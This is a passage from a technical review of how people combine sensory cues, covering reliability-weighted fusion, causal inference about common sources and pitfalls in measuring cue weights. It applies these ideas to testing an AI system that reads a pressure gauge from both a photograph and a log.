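The next trials introduced conflicts between the cues, and participants saw and felt each ridge at the same time. For one ridge in each pair, the seen and felt heights averaged 55 mm and differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm, in either direction. The other ridge had the same height for both senses, between 47 and 63 mm. Participants again said which ridge was taller.

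Suppose the conflicting ridge looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high. To someone who relied only on sight, it would seem as tall as an ordinary ridge of 58 mm, and to someone who relied only on touch, as tall as one of 52 mm. The point of subjective equality therefore reveals the weight:

visual weight = (point of subjective equality − felt height) / (seen height − felt height).

If it lies at 55 mm, sight and touch have equal weight. Given the thresholds above, the rule predicts about 56.9 mm without noise and 52.9 mm with the most noise.

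As the noise increased, the measured points moved from the seen height towards the felt height and lay close to the predictions. This match is impressive because the predictions came entirely from the single-sense trials, with nothing adjusted to fit the conflict trials. Participants had no feedback, and none noticed the conflicts. The noise level also changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights within the one second each ridge was present.

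Under the rule, visual capture occurs when vision is much more precise than touch. A visual weight of 0.96, like that in Rock and Victor's experiment, would require visual estimates with a standard deviation about one-fifth that of touch. For Ernst and Banks's clearest ridge, the standard deviation for vision was about half that for touch.

An observer can weight cues this way without calculating variances. Ernst and Banks suggested that groups of neurons, each tuned to a preferred height, could do the weighting automatically. The noisier the image, the broader the peak of activity around one height. Multiplying the visual and haptic activity point by point gives a new peak closer to the sharper of the two. A neural network could in principle do something similar, so a model may weight its inputs sensibly without being able to report their reliability.

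### Sight and sound

In ventriloquism, vision overrides hearing, so the voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth. In *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, Alais and Burr (2004) asked whether this too depends on reliability. If it does, hearing should override vision when the visual stimulus is blurred enough.

Researchers showed people brief, faint blobs of light on a large screen and played them clicks, setting each click's apparent position by varying the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. On each trial, people judged which of two presentations was further to the left. The standard deviation of their position estimates was about 6 degrees for the clicks and ranged from about 1 degree for the smallest blobs to about 20 for the largest. The researchers then presented a blob and a click together, up to 10 degrees apart, and asked people to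 think of them as one event, like a ball hitting the screen.

People placed the event close to the blob when it was 4 degrees wide and close to the click when it was 64 degrees wide. At 32 degrees, where sight and hearing were about equally precise, they placed it roughly midway between the two. The single-sense measurements again predicted these positions closely, with no adjustable parameters.

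This reversal is hard to explain with a fixed ranking of the senses, because the task was spatial throughout. The reversal does require extreme blur. The clicks gave only one of the usual cues to direction, which made hearing about six times less precise than normal. Alais and Burr estimate that with natural hearing a blur of about 10 degrees would be enough to produce it, but that is still a gross distortion that people rarely encounter in daily life.

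The study also tests combination more strictly than Ernst and Banks's did. For each of six people, the researchers chose a blob size that made sight about as precise as hearing, then compared precision with both cues to precision with the better cue alone. All six were more precise with both. The improvement was significant for only two of them individually, but it was clear across the group (p = 0.01), and nobody's result differed significantly from the rule's prediction. One of the six was an author of the paper, and the participants had trained extensively on the hearing task, so the experiment is better evidence that people can combine cues this way than that they usually do.

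### Pitfalls in measuring weights

*Statistically Optimal Multisensory Cue Integration* (Rohde, van Dam and Ernst, 2016) gives newcomers step-by-step instructions for such experiments, with example code. Most of the method would apply to the gauge. A tester would measure how much the model's readings scatter with only the photograph and with only the log, calculate the predicted weights, and then present both sources with small conflicts between them. But several mistakes could spoil the result.

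Testing with a single conflict can give the wrong weights. Suppose the model reads the dial 0.1 bar too low on average. With the needle at 6.0 and the log at 6.4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8 × 5.9 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 6.0. The answer matches the needle exactly, so the tester concludes that the log has no influence. Scarfe shows that a conflict in one cue disappears from the answer if the other cue has an opposite bias in proportion to the ratio of the weights. Testing conflicts in both directions solves the problem. With the log at 5.6, the same model answers 5.84. The log has moved by 0.8 bar and the answer by 0.16, which gives the correct weight of 0.2. Ernst and Banks made this kind of comparison by estimating weights from the slope across all their conflicts.

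Another mistake is to measure a cue's reliability while the other cue is still present. If the log stays at 6.2 while the tester moves the needle, the model's answer moves only 0.8 times as far as the needle. If the tester varies the log instead and holds the needle still, the answer moves only 0.2 times as far as the log. Both inputs then look less reliable than they are, especially the log, so the predicted weights favor the needle too heavily. Scarfe found that some published studies of people had made this mistake.

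A larger conflict between the cues moves the observer's answer further, which makes the weights easier to measure, but it also makes the observer more likely to treat the cues as unrelated. Scarfe reports that Rohde and colleagues recommend conflicts of about 1 to 1.5 times the smallest difference that people can reliably detect, and never more than twice that difference.

### Weight shifts and precision gains

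The inverse-variance rule makes two predictions, each of which rules out different alternatives to it. When the cues conflict, the answer should shift towards the more reliable cue by a calculable amount. When both cues are present, answers should vary less than with either cue alone.

The table compares four strategies for the gauge, with the needle at 6.0 and the log at 6.4. All figures are in bar. The photograph always has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the standard deviations of the answers apply to readings without a conflict.

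| Strategy | Noisy log (0.4): average answer | Noisy log: standard deviation | Equally good log (0.2): average answer | Equally good log: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by reliability | 6.08 | 0.18 | 6.20 | 0.14 |
| Use only the best cue | 6.00 | 0.20 | 6.00 or 6.40 | 0.20 |
| Take a plain average | 6.20 | 0.22 | 6.20 | 0.14 |
| Switch between cues, each in proportion to its reliability | 6.08 | 0.25 | 6.20 | 0.20 |

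Weighting and switching can produce the same average answer, as with the blending and switching models described earlier. Scarfe considers this a main reason why a shift in weights alone is poor evidence of combination. The scatter of the answers differs, however, because switching doubles the variance. Alais and Burr (2019), in *Cue Combination Within a Bayesian Framework*, call the precision test critical because someone who switches does no better than with the best single cue, and usually does worse.

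But with the precision test, it is hard to distinguish weighting cues from simply using the best one. In Ernst and Banks's condition without noise, the single-sense thresholds of 0.04 and 0.085 predict a combined threshold of about 0.036. The gain over vision alone is about 10%, or 0.2 mm on a 55 mm ridge. Two equally reliable cues give the largest possible gain, 29%, because combining them reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √2. The gain falls to 11% if one cue has twice the standard deviation of the other, as in the gauge example, and to 5% if it has three times.

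Scarfe replotted Ernst and Banks's thresholds and found that they clearly distinguish combining the cues from using only the best one at just one noise level, 133%, where sight and touch were about equally precise. At the other three levels, the threshold for both senses together looks the same as the threshold for the better sense alone. Ernst and Banks reported no statistical test of the difference at 133% and didn't explain their error bars. Their paper therefore gives much stronger evidence for the weights than for a gain in precision.

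Scarfe simulated hundreds of thousands of such experiments with observers who combined cues perfectly. With a design that followed Rohde and colleagues' guidelines (four observers, about 150 trials per curve and one cue twice as variable as the other), an experiment had only about a 25% chance of showing that these observers were more precise than people who used only the better cue. When the cues conflicted by 6 mm, experiments could distinguish the two strategies well across the recommended range of reliabilities. With 3 mm conflicts, the chance of success fell quickly as the cues became less equal in reliability. Real experiments would probably do worse, because the simulated observers never got bored, pressed the wrong key or had biased senses.

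The tests differ in power because the variance V(w) hardly changes near the best weight, so a wide range of weights produces nearly the same precision, whereas the average answer in a conflict moves in direct proportion to the weight. A tester can therefore measure the log's weight better with conflicts, and then use the scatter to check for switching. If an AI model answers in numbers, the tester can also look at the individual answers, which will form two clusters if the model is switching and the conflict is large compared with the noise.

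Scarfe also warns against the common shortcut of plotting predicted against observed values and reporting how well a straight line fits. In the simulations, data from observers who combined cues often fitted the predictions of the best-cue strategy about as well as those of the correct one. The usual measure, R², shows only how closely the points follow some straight line, so predictions could be far too high or too low and still score well.

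### Judging gains against the best single cue

Even a large and significant gain in precision can be an illusion if researchers compare it with the wrong baseline. Suppose two people never combine cues. The first has a standard deviation of 2 for sight and 4 for touch, and the second has the reverse. Each relies on their better sense, so each has a standard deviation of 2 when both cues are available. But the group average is 3 for each sense alone, so a comparison of group averages shows a fall from 3 to 2. This apparent gain of 33% is more than perfect combination could achieve.

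Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, show that using the wrong comparison can make people appear to combine cues when they don't. They simulated 18 people who each followed only their better cue. Thirteen were more precise with one cue and five with the other, and the worse cue was always three times as noisy. Performance with both cues was significantly better than with the cue that was better for the group as a whole (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than with each person's own best cue (p = 0.388).

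In larger simulations of experiments with 30 people, the group comparison found false gains in up to 100% of experiments, while the individual comparison kept false positives within the usual 5%. The error is worst when about half the group is better with each cue, and it disappears when everyone is better with the same one. Trying to make the cues equally reliable is good practice for other reasons, but it makes a mixed group, and therefore this error, more likely.

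Scheller and Nardini screened 45 studies published between 2002 and 2022 and found that 80% of them, including some of their own, had used the error-prone comparison. They list Ernst and Banks's study among these, and Alais and Burr's among the minority that compared each person with their own best cue. The people in the studies with the flawed comparison may still have combined cues, but the data need a new analysis before they count as evidence of a gain.

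Agreement with the rule's prediction can't replace this comparison. In the simulation of 18 people, precision with both cues also did not differ significantly from the prediction for perfect combination, because that prediction was almost the same as the best single cue's precision.

The stricter comparison makes real gains harder to detect. It needs cues of similar reliability, and enough trials to establish which cue is better for each person. Likewise, a tester who averages results over several vision-language models needs a separate baseline for each model if some read dials better and others read text better.

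### A recent test in touch

*Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) compared three strategies: weighting cues by reliability, relying only on the best cue (winner-take-all) and taking a plain average. In three experiments, 34 students held coin-like disks by the edge, between thumb and index finger, and judged without seeing them which of two felt larger. This grip provides three cues to size. One is the distance between the thumb and finger, and the other two are the dents the disk makes in the skin of each, which are sharper for a smaller disk.

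The researchers first measured each cue alone. Hard thimbles removed the skin cues and left only finger distance, while touching the disk's edge with one finger left only that finger's skin cue. They then predicted how precise each student would be with all three cues under each strategy, and determined which strategy best explained the results.

In the first experiment, the standard disk had a radius of 15 mm, and finger distance was far more reliable than the skin cues. Weighting by reliability best fitted eight of the 12 students, but its average probability was only 0.56, compared with 0.37 for winner-take-all. The second experiment used smaller disks to strengthen the skin cues. Weighting by reliability best fitted eight of the 11 students, with an average probability of 0.61.

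These counts are weak evidence. Allen and Goldreich had run the same analysis on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. Without cue conflicts, it correctly classified 677 of the 1,000 who weighted cues by reliability, but it put 516 of the 1,000 who used only the best cue in the same category. If everyone in such an experiment used only the best cue, the analysis could therefore easily classify half of them as optimal. With conflicts, it correctly classified 870 of the 1,000 who weighted by reliability, 843 of the 1,000 who used only the best cue, and 989 of the 1,000 who took a plain average.

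For the third experiment, the researchers printed oval disks whose width and edge curvature matched round disks of different sizes. One was as wide as a disk with a radius of 13 mm, but its edges curved like those of a disk with a radius of 7 mm. Someone who relied only on finger distance would feel a radius of 13 mm. Someone who took a plain average of the three cues would feel 9 mm, because both skin cues indicate 7 mm and only finger distance indicates 13 mm. If finger distance were four times as reliable as each skin cue, someone who weighted the cues by reliability would feel 11 mm.

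Ten of the 11 students fitted the weighting strategy, with an average probability of 0.98. The other student clearly relied on the best cue alone. That student was the only left-hander, and everyone had used their right hand, but one case is not enough to show that handedness was the reason.

The study provides good evidence against winner-take-all and plain averaging for this task. It did not include switching as a candidate, although switching predicts the same average shift as weighting. The scatter of the judgements gives some evidence against switching. In three of the four conflict conditions, judgements were generally more precise than with any single cue, which switching could not have produced. In the fourth, the oval described above, judgements were especially noisy.

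## Judging whether two cues have the same source

The inverse-variance rule works only if both cues come from the same source. Suppose a listener hears a voice 20 degrees to the left, sees an unrelated face 20 degrees to the right, and can locate both equally well. The rule gives each cue a weight of one half and places the speaker straight ahead, where there is nobody. The rule also makes the listener too confident, because the combined variance depends only on how noisy the two cues are and is as low when they are 40 degrees apart as when they coincide.

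Forced fusion means combining cues as if they always had the same source. It did little harm in the experiments described so far, because the experimenters kept the conflicts small or asked people to treat the cues as one event. Beierholm, Shams and colleagues (2007) make this point about Alais and Burr's experiment. They add that the main mistake a ventriloquist's audience makes is to treat the voice and the puppet's movements as having the same source.

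The same thing can happen in the plant if someone files the photograph with a neighbouring gauge's log entry, because the weighted average of the two readings then doesn't give the pressure in either line.

Shams and Beierholm, in *Humans’ multisensory perception, from integration to segregation, follows Bayesian inference*, describe an experiment in which ten people saw up to four flashes, heard up to four beeps, and reported both numbers. Across all the combinations, the influence of one sense on the other declined smoothly as the numbers moved apart, with no sharp switch from fusing the cues to separating them. The double-flash illusion mentioned earlier was common with one flash and two beeps, but one flash with four beeps produced little or no interaction. At an intermediate difference, people who got three flashes and one beep often reported two flashes and one beep, so the sound shifted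 what they saw without fully determining it.

### Two hypotheses about the source

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed a model that covers this whole range. In the model, an ideal observer senses a light at position xV and a sound at position xA but doesn't know whether they have one source (C = 1) or two (C = 2).

Under the first hypothesis, the light and the sound share one true location, drawn from a Gaussian prior centred straight ahead, and xV and xA each equal that location plus their own noise. Under the second, the light and the sound have separate locations, drawn independently from the same prior, and xV and xA each equal the corresponding location plus their own noise. The model has four parameters: the standard deviations of the visual noise (σV), the auditory noise (σA) and the prior over locations (σP), and the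 prior probability p that the two cues have a common source.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a common source after the observer has sensed both cues:

P(C = 1 | xV, xA) = p·L₁ / [p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₂].

The likelihoods L₁ and L₂ are how probable this pair of positions is under each hypothesis. The observer doesn't know the true locations, so each likelihood is an average over all possible locations, weighted by the prior. A wide gap between the cues is very unlikely if there is only one source, because noise has to account for all of it, but common if there are two.

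The observer also works out where the sound would be under each hypothesis. With one source, the best estimate is the inverse-variance average of the light, the sound and the prior. With two, the light is irrelevant and the estimate uses only the sound and the prior. The final answer mixes the two:

estimate = P(C = 1)·(fused estimate) + P(C = 2)·(separate estimate),

where both probabilities take the sensed positions into account. This mixture has the lowest expected squared error. Forced fusion is the special case in which p equals 1, and an observer with p equal to 0 never combines the cues at all.

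### A worked example

Körding and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers in the experiment described below. The average values were 2.14° for visual noise, 9.2° for auditory noise, 12.3° for the prior over locations and 0.28 for the prior probability of a common source. The first three correspond to variances of 4.58, 84.64 and 151.29.

Suppose the observer senses the sound at 0° and the light at 5°. A sound at 0° is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the comparison depends on how likely a light at 5° is under each hypothesis, given the sound's position.

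If the light and the sound have the same source, the sound and the prior both point to 0°. Their reliabilities add up to 1/84.64 + 1/151.29 = 1/54.3, so the source's location has a variance of 54.3. Visual noise adds 4.58, for a total of 58.9. The light's sensed position should therefore follow a bell curve around 0° with a standard deviation of 7.67°, and the height of that curve at 5° is 0.0421.

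With two sources, the sound carries no information about the light. The variance is 151.29 + 4.58 = 155.9, the standard deviation is 12.5°, and the height of this wider curve at 5° is 0.0295. Bayes' rule gives

P(C = 1) = (0.28 × 0.0421) / (0.28 × 0.0421 + 0.72 × 0.0295) = 0.36.

For a light at 20°, the heights are 0.00174 and 0.00886, and the probability of a common source falls to 0.07.

The fused estimate gives the light a weight of 0.92, which puts the source at 4.6° when the light is at 5°. The separate estimate for the sound is 0°. Mixing the two, with a weight of 0.36 on the fused estimate, gives 0.36 × 4.6 = 1.6°. The table shows the results for other positions of the light, with the sound always at 0°.

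| Light sensed at | Probability of a common source | Sound's location under forced fusion | Sound's location in the mixture | Shift as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.39 | 0° | 0° | – |
| 5° | 0.36 | 4.6° | 1.6° | 33% |
| 10° | 0.27 | 9.2° | 2.5° | 25% |
| 20° | 0.07 | 18.4° | 1.3° | 7% |
| 30° | 0.005 | 27.7° | 0.1° | 0.5% |

Under forced fusion, the sound's estimated location moves with the light without limit. In the mixture it moves by at most about 2.5° and then returns towards 0°, so the light has no single weight. Körding and colleagues conclude that measuring linear weights cannot fully describe an observer of this kind. Likewise, in the gauge case, a tester who finds that the log has a weight of one quarter at a conflict of 0.4 bar can't assume the same weight at 3 bar.

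Even when both cues are at 0°, the probability of a common source is only 0.39, because the prior is low and hearing is so imprecise that two unrelated cues can easily seem to coincide. Agreement in an unusual place is stronger evidence. If the observer senses both cues at 20°, the probability rises to 0.60, because two separate sources would rarely both be so far from the centre. Similarly, if a line normally runs near 6 bar, a dial and a log entry that both show 9 bar are more likely to have the same source than a pair that both show 6.

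### The localisation experiment

The data came from 19 students at the California Institute of Technology. The researchers excluded a twentieth, who was very poor at locating the sounds. On each trial, a small striped patch appeared on a screen for 35 milliseconds, a burst of noise came through headphones, or both happened at once. The researchers had filtered the noise for each person so that it seemed to come from one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right. The patch appeared at one of the same five positions, chosen independently of the sound's position. Participants pressed one key to report where they had seen the patch and another to report where they had heard the noise, and received no feedback.

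Asking for both locations lets people show that they have kept the cues apart. The 25 combinations of light and sound, with two reports for each and five possible keys per report, gave 250 response frequencies. The causal inference model, with four fitted parameters, explained 97% of the variance in these frequencies, compared with 56% for forced fusion. Körding and colleagues also fitted the model to half of each person's data and applied it to the other half, where it still explained 96%.

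The comparison with forced fusion is less impressive than it sounds, because an observer who always fuses the cues gives the same location for both, which people plainly didn't do. The other models were harder to beat. The table shows how much worse each one fitted than causal inference, as the average difference in log-likelihood per person. A difference of 11 means a person's answers were about 60,000 times more probable under the causal inference model.

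| Model | Assumption | Log-likelihood relative to causal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | One source or two, with answers that minimise squared error | 0 |
| Causal inference with maximisation | The same, but people choose the key most likely to be exactly right | −11 ± 3 |
| Roach and colleagues | Nearby positions are likelier; all distant pairs are equally likely | −18 ± 6 |
| Bresciani and colleagues | The further apart the positions, the less likely the pair | −22 ± 6 |
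| Full segregation | Two sources on every trial | −25 ± 7 |
| Full integration (forced fusion) | One source on every trial | −311 ± 28 |

The model that never combines the cues fits much better than the one that always combines them, which agrees with the low fitted prior of 0.28. So most of the evidence for causal inference as such lies in the differences of 11 to 25, not in the difference of 311. The smaller differences are still large, and the model with no combination predicted much less influence of the light on the sound than people showed.

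The model also explains a strange result from an earlier experiment by Wallace and colleagues, in which participants pointed to a sound and said whether it had the same source as a light. When they reported two sources, they pointed to the side of the sound away from the light, as if the light had repelled it. Körding and colleagues attribute this to selection. Suppose the light is 5° to the right and the sound is straight ahead. When noise shifts the heard position to the right, towards the light, people report one source. The trials on which they report two sources are therefore mostly those when noise shifted it to the left. The model explained 87% of the variance in these pointing errors and 72% in the reports of a common source. A tester could create the same apparent repulsion by analysing only the runs in which an AI system had flagged a mismatch between the dial and the log.

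### Averaging, selecting and matching

An observer who knows that the probability of a common source is 0.36 can still choose an answer in several ways. One is the mixture above, which researchers call model averaging. In model selection, the observer adopts the likelier hypothesis and ignores the other. In probability matching, the observer picks a hypothesis at random, choosing a common source on 36% of such trials.

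With the light at 5°, averaging always gives 1.6° and selection always gives 0°. Matching gives 4.6° on 36% of trials and 0° on the rest, so its average is also 1.6°. Only the spread of individual answers distinguishes matching from averaging, as with the blending and switching gauge readers described earlier.

*Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010) examined that spread by testing 146 people on a similar task with loudspeakers behind a screen. Participants moved a cursor to the exact location instead of pressing one of five keys. For 110 people, one strategy fitted clearly better than the others. That strategy was matching for 82 of them, averaging for 18 and selection for 10.

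This is surprising, because matching makes people less accurate. If a green light comes on 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time, while someone who matches the frequencies is right only 58%. Wozny and colleagues suggest that matching may help people discover patterns in a changing environment, although their own stimuli had no patterns. They acknowledge that the answers in Körding's experiment formed a single peak, which fits averaging better. The strategy people use may depend on the instructions and how they respond.

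It may also depend on what the researchers assume about noise. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people five tasks with lights and sounds. Matching generally fitted best, averaging often fitted equally well, and selection fitted worst. But the choice between strategies affected the fit much less than the assumed shapes of the noise and the prior did. Researchers usually assume that noise is the same at every location and that the prior is a single bell curve, and both assumptions fitted badly. Noise was lowest straight ahead and rose towards the sides before levelling off, and the prior had a sharp central peak with broad tails. The evidence against selection is therefore fairly consistent, but the count of 82 matchers is less secure than it looks, because Wozny and colleagues made the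 same two assumptions.

The strategies would be even harder to tell apart in AI models that answer in words. *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect* (2017) studies people who hear one syllable while watching a face pronounce another. It assumes averaging partly because syllables are categories, so telling the strategies apart would have required a much larger set of stimuli.

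### When people lose the separate cues

An observer who fuses two cues may or may not keep the separate estimates. *Combining Sensory Information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002) tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among three objects. Suppose two bars look and feel 55 mm tall, while a third looks 58 mm and feels 52 mm. If sight and touch have equal weight, all three have a fused height of 55 mm. Someone who keeps only the fused estimate can't pick out the third bar, even when the difference is large enough to be obvious to either sense alone.

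People could do the task with sight and touch. According to Hillis and colleagues, they often noticed that the seen and felt sizes disagreed and chose the bar on that basis. In the version where both cues were visual, people judged the slant of a surface from its texture and from the difference between the two eyes' views. When these cues pointed in opposite directions, people did worse than they could have with one cue alone. Hillis and colleagues concluded that fusion is mandatory within a sense but not between senses.

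Hospedales and Vijayakumar (2009), in *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, think it is too strong to say that fusion within vision is mandatory. If it were, people would never detect the odd surface, however far the experimenters separated the two cues, provided that the weighted average stayed the same. In the data, people missed it over a limited range of separations and began to detect it beyond that range. The safer conclusion is that people fuse cues more strongly within a sense than between senses.

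Hospedales and Vijayakumar refitted the results with a causal inference model that adds one parameter, the prior probability of a common source. The fitted prior was higher for two visual cues than for sight and touch. This makes sense because texture and depth at the same point in an image nearly always belong to one surface, whereas people can hold one object while looking at another. On the slant task, the model's predicted detection limits were off by 2.6° for the participant shown in detail, compared with 3.9° and 5.0° for two simpler models. On the size task, the errors for the participant shown were 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 mm, which are too close to clearly favour any of the models.

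Mandatory fusion would be a flaw in a gauge reader. If the system kept only a combined pressure, it couldn't report that the dial and the log disagreed, which may be more useful to the operator than the pressure itself.

### Whether people allow for noise

In the causal inference model, the distance at which two cues start to seem unrelated depends on how noisy they are. A simpler observer might use a fixed limit, such as 25 degrees, regardless of noise. In *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018) compared these two strategies in heading perception, the judgement of which way one is moving.

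Eleven people felt their bodies move, mainly through the inner ear, while watching a moving image that suggested travel in the same direction or in one up to 40° away. The image had three levels of reliability. In one task, people judged whether the two directions were the same. In another, they judged whether their body had moved to the left or right of straight ahead. This second task tests causal inference indirectly, through the image's influence on their answers.

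The researchers fitted Bayesian, fixed-limit and forced-fusion observers to each task separately and then to all the data together, including trials with only one cue. The table gives the probability, corrected for chance, that each strategy was the most common among people.

| Data | Bayesian | Fixed limit | Forced fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same or different?" | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| "Left or right?" | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
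| All tasks together | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

(In the first row, the fusion observer reports "same" with a probability that ignores the gap. In the last row, 0.08 is the combined figure for observers who infer the source in the first task but always fuse in the second.)

A different model does best in each row. The left-or-right task was close to uninformative, and a researcher who used it alone could easily have concluded that people always fuse these cues. The joint analysis makes this unlikely and favours the fixed limit over the Bayesian rule by about six to one, which Acerbi and colleagues call positive but not decisive evidence. They suspect that people follow some imperfect rule that resembles a fixed limit over the range tested.

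This is consistent with Ernst and Banks, because people may weight cues by reliability once they have decided to combine them, but use a cruder rule to decide whether to do so. It does mean the theory's best-supported claim is that a cue's influence falls as the gap between the cues grows. The evidence that people correctly tolerate larger gaps when a cue gets noisier is much weaker.

### How much the fitted priors explain

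*Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (February 2026) still describes Bayesian causal inference as the dominant account of how people decide whether cues have the same source. *The Bayesian boom* (2014) summarises an objection to Bayesian models from Bowers and Davis, who argue that freely chosen priors and likelihoods produce "just so" stories in which almost any behaviour turns out to be optimal. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) makes the same objection. Defenders usually reply that particular Bayesian models can be refuted even though the framework cannot, as in a passage quoted in *How to grow a self*.

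The model of Körding and colleagues has only four parameters, so it is unlikely to fit 250 frequencies by accident. Predicting the second half of the data from the first doesn't fully answer the critics, though, because both halves came from the same people doing the same task. A more informative test is to change the conditions and see whether the fitted priors still predict people's responses.

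Shams and Beierholm report one such test. The same people did the localisation task twice, a week apart, once with high-contrast lights and once with low-contrast lights. Their visual performance was up to 41% worse with low contrast. If the priors only absorbed errors in the fit, they should have changed too. But when the researchers used the priors from the low-contrast session to predict the high-contrast data, the explained variance fell only from 97% to 95%. When they used the high-contrast priors to predict the low-contrast data, it fell from 75% to 74%.

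Liu and colleagues estimated the noise and the prior over locations from trials with a single cue, then used their shapes to predict responses on trials with both. The predictions were good only after the researchers allowed the noise to grow by about 15% for vision and 58% for hearing when both cues were present. They suggest that the noise grows because people have to divide their attention. A tester who measures how well an AI model reads the dial alone and the log alone should check that it reads each one as precisely when given both.

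The prior probability of a common source is harder to defend. Single-cue trials cannot measure it, and Acerbi and colleagues point out that it has no independent measure. In their experiment the two directions matched on 20% of trials, but the fitted prior was 0.56. The fitted prior also varies between similar experiments. Körding and colleagues found an average of 0.28, while Wozny and colleagues found 0.57 for nearly the same task, with a much wider prior over locations (33° instead of 12.3°). Using Wozny and colleagues' values in the worked example raises the probability of a common source from 0.36 to 0.80 for a light at 5°, and from 0.07 to 0.41 for a light at 20°. The model thus predicts the general pattern in a new setting, but the actual numbers require a new fit.

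### From coordinates to pixels and sound

In all these models, the experimenter supplies the positions of the light and the sound as numbers. The models also treat the prior probability of a common source as fixed. Körding and colleagues say this is reasonable only within an experiment, since in ordinary life the probability depends on timing, context and experience. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* (2026) extends the model to use timing and number together when judging whether cues share a source. For a gauge, the equivalent would be to compare the times of the log entry and the photograph as well as the two pressures. But someone still has to extract these quantities from the raw inputs.

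*Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* (eLife, 2025) presents a model that takes the pixels of a video and the samples of its soundtrack as input and processes them with a grid of simple detectors. Each detector tracks changes in the brightness of one pixel and in the loudness of the sound, smooths both signals over time, and multiplies them. The product is large only where the picture changes in step with the sound, for example around a speaker's mouth. In a video of a ventriloquist, the model's response was concentrated on the dummy's face whenever the dummy appeared to speak.

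To simulate localisation experiments, the researchers also gave each detector sound from its own direction. Multiplying a visual and an auditory bell curve gives the inverse-variance estimate, so the pattern of activity across the grid provides the fused location. The total activity falls as the light and the sound move apart in space or time, and a fitted formula converts this total into the probability of a common source. The model then mixes the fused and separate estimates as Körding and colleagues' model does.

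The detector model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the data from the original experiment, slightly better than those of the original model. Both models used four parameters, but the detector model had no prior for a common source or for central locations. Across 69 experiments with 534 people, 110 rats and two monkeys, its average correlation with the data was above 0.97. The same detectors also predicted where 20 people looked while watching videos of conversations, without any fitted parameters.

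Not needing a prior is a smaller advantage than it seems. The formula that converts activity into a probability has a fitted slope and intercept, and the intercept makes a common source more or less likely for every pair of stimuli, much as the prior did. The researchers also chose the parameters to maximise the correlation, which has the weakness Scarfe describes in straight-line fits. In the localisation simulations, the inputs were still simple bell curves of light and sound rather than recordings of the original stimuli, and the width of each curve represented that sense's uncertainty.

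The result shows that a system can judge whether cues belong together without representing the two hypotheses or calculating their likelihoods. But the model includes no information about language, so it can explain when a mismatched face changes the syllable people hear, but not which syllable they hear instead. At the plant, a detector of this kind could match a day's video of a needle to a stream of logged values, because the two would rise and fall together even if one was always 0.3 bar too high. It could not match a single photograph to a single log entry, where the evidence for a common source is a tag number and a time.

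## How people misweight cues

In the experiments described so far, people mostly combined cues roughly as an ideal observer would. In other experiments, they clearly departed from this by giving one sense too much weight, gaining nothing from a second cue, or following a cue that seemed more trustworthy than it was. The table sorts these failures by what goes wrong and gives an equivalent for the gauge.

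| What goes wrong | How it could happen at the gauge | How it shows in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The dial and the log are equally reliable, but the reader favours the dial | Answers lie too close to the dial when the two disagree |
| No full combination | The reader uses the dial on some days and the log on others | Two cues give little or no more precision than the better one |
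| Misjudged reliability | A sharp photograph of a vibrating needle looks trustworthy | A cue's weight rises with confidence even when accuracy falls |
| Biased cues | The camera angle makes every dial reading too high | Answers are consistent but wrong on average |
| Attention | Someone asks what the photograph shows instead of what the pressure is | The same evidence gets different weights |

The rows overlap because misjudged reliability, bias and attention are possible causes of the wrong weights and missing gains that experimenters see in people's answers.

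### Too much weight on vision

*Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization* (Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin, 2003) compared the inverse-variance rule with visual capture. Ten people wore a head-mounted display that showed a bump made of random dots, and headphones that played a burst of noise. To make vision less reliable, the researchers scattered between 10% and 62% of the dots at random depths. On trials with both cues, people compared the positions of two stimuli. In one, the bump was 1.5° left of centre and the sound 1.5° right. In the other, the bump and the sound were in the same place.

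Vision had a weight of about 0.8 at the lowest noise level and about 0.5 at the highest. The weights therefore shifted with reliability, which is consistent with the rule but not with visual capture. But people consistently gave vision more weight than their precision with each sense alone justified.

Battaglia and colleagues suggest that people underestimate the noise in vision because they expect it to be precise. Suppose sight and hearing both have a variance of 4, so they should be weighted equally. If the expectation lowers a person's estimate of the visual variance to 3, the visual weight becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4), or 0.57. A model with this expectation as its prior fitted the measured weights closely, but the researchers had chosen the prior using the same data. They acknowledge that a proper test would apply it to other stimuli.

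Alais and Burr had found no such lean towards vision, but they tested only six people, all with extensive training on the hearing task. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, ran a closely matched experiment with 36 untrained people and registered their peer-reviewed methods before collecting data. They adjusted the size of the visual blob for each person until sight was about as precise as hearing, so the rule predicted weights near one half. They presented conflicts in both directions, each about as large as the smallest offset the person could reliably hear. Each person completed 4,680 trials in the main experiment over two days.

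People were about as precise with both cues as predicted, with no significant shortfall (p = 0.37). Of the 36 people, 24 were significantly more precise with both cues than with their better one. But as a group they gave vision significantly too much weight compared with the prediction (p < 0.0001), and 20 people did so individually.

### Right precision with wrong weights

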